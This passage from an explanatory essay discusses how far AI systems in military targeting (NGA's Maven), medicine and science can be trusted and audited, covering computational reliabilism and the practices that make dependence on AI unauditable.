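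People do have a role, mostly before and after the machine processes the data. Whitworth said that humans have to train the models to make sure they are right. The agency also accredits models against common standards, and had approved two by May 2025, nine months after the programme began. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes AI that sifts the data and sends alerts, and analysts who investigate and add context. That division of labour makes sense because algorithms are still worse than analysts at interpreting context, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. However, analysts who start from alerts will see the model's false alarms but little of what it missed.

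Adopting a system like NGA Maven, the agency's main targeting system, can quickly shrink the staff available to do the work without it. Whitworth said that a team of 20 using Maven had matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000 people. If the software failed, those 20 could not do the work of 2,000, however skilled they were.

Army leaders hope that Maven will help a unit make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which may be enough to look at an image but not to seek a second source. Whitworth called the distinction between combatants and non-combatants vital, but then said the best measure of a year's progress was "how quickly you're running inference", meaning how fast the models produce their answers. Speed matters in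 war, but measuring it doesn't show whether the answers are right.

Federal News Network's *AI Goes to War* (October 2026) asked whether, when the stakes are high enough, AI should ever make a decision before people can verify it. One response is to have other AI systems do the checking, but they may share the first system's errors. Another is to check a random sample afterwards, which works for maps but comes too late for anyone killed by mistake. If the target is in enemy territory, it may also be impossible to establish what was there.

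When a decision can't be reversed, the model must be tested beforehand in conditions like those in which the unit will use it. That is difficult when conditions change quickly. Whitworth described a system that lets soldiers train a new model in the field in hours or days instead of months, but each new model needs its own test, and even 3,000 quick checks would take a working day. Commanders could also allow more time for each decision. They may have good reasons not to, such as an enemy about to fire, but the pace is partly their choice, unlike the rate of crossings in a particle collider.

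### Can a reliable system deserve trust without being transparent?

The NGA's reliance on training and accreditation reflects a common view that people can trust a machine with a good record even if they cannot follow its steps. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that most people take this view of machine learning without stating it. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) developed the view into a theory called *computational reliabilism*, originally for computer simulations. Under this theory, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true results.

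They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A reliable espresso machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, but nobody should expect a second good cup from a bad machine that made one by luck. The drinker does not need to know how either machine works.

Durán and Formanek do ask for reasons to think that a process is reliable, and name four sources:

- tests of whether the program does its calculations correctly and whether the results match measurements of the world;
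- agreement between models built in different ways;
- a history of successes and failures;
- expert knowledge, which is weak evidence by itself.

Each source must be reliable too, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that reliability depends on sound scientific practice and scrutiny by other researchers as well as on accuracy. Durán discusses a neural network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with a reported accuracy of about 95%. Its developers had tested it carefully by ordinary technical standards. But accurately sorting one set of photographs does not show that criminality is visible in a face, and Durán counts the system as unreliable.

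Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that the theory leaves out the user. Suppose a robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will look again. Both use the same software, but only the second user has a reliable way of forming beliefs. Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required reliability depends on what is at stake, and that most users cannot assess reliability themselves and need independent certification.

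Buijsman, in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, adds that an AI system may be reliable for a substantial range of inputs but not for all of them, and proposes judging its reliability over a restricted range. A model that recognises vehicles might therefore deserve trust on desert images but not on snow images, and its users would need to know which kind they had. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, goes further and argues that an account of a system's reliability must include the system's inner features.

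Durán and Formanek are right that people can have good reasons to believe an opaque system. Doctors do not need to follow six neural networks through 1.4 million heartbeats if a fair test shows how often the diagnosis is wrong. But Durán and Formanek's theory makes auditing more important, because without transparency the evidence has to come from tests, records and past results. Under their theory, it is not enough that a system is impressive or that nobody has complained about it.

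### How dependence becomes unauditable

People depend on an AI system if they could no longer do the work without it, whether or not they can audit it. Astronomers depend on software because they cannot look at seven million telescope alerts a night, but they can still check a random sample of what the software rejected, as long as someone keeps the images. Conversely, a family could easily do without a smart thermostat whose decisions nobody can reconstruct.

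More data almost unavoidably produces the first kind of dependence, while the second usually also requires decisions by the people who buy and run the system.

| Decision | What it takes away |
|---|---|
| Delete the readings that the AI did not flag | The chance to find misses |
| Have people review only flagged cases | A measure of how many events the system misses |
| Install updates without testing them again | Evidence about the version in use |
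| Buy a service without rights to its readings and logs | The means for anyone but the seller to investigate |
| Let people work only with the AI's answer in view | People who can judge a case without it |

Each of these saves money or time, and some are unavoidable in particular cases, such as deletion at a particle detector.

Purchases deserve particular attention because they are hard to reverse. In July 2026, *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions* (Vance, 2026) reported that the NGA was looking for commercial AI to detect changes to the Earth's surface worldwide. The agency's analysts can audit what it buys if the contracts give them access to test results, version histories and the images in which the software found no change. Otherwise, the agency will have to rely on the seller's claims. If a system is classified, cleared inspectors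 may be able to audit it, but the public cannot.

The loss of unaided skill, in the last row of the table, affects both fallback and auditing. Reference labels for images and heart traces come from people who can judge a case without the AI. If those people lose that ability, a random sample will still produce an error rate, but the rate will be wrong. Reviewers who have learned to judge cases as the AI does will miss its errors, making the rate too low. Novelly (2026), in *AI skills are becoming part of the hiring baseline*, reports that the NGA is building AI skills into its hiring and its training for existing employees. Such training does not prevent the loss of unaided skill, because an analyst can become very good at working with a model while getting worse at reading an image without one.

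In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that it is not necessarily harmful for doctors to practise one task less and turn to others, as long as hospitals preserve the abilities they need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend scheduling periods of work with the AI switched off and keeping separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. If hospitals chose the cases for those periods at random from everything the AI had processed, the doctors would get practice while producing reference labels for an audit.
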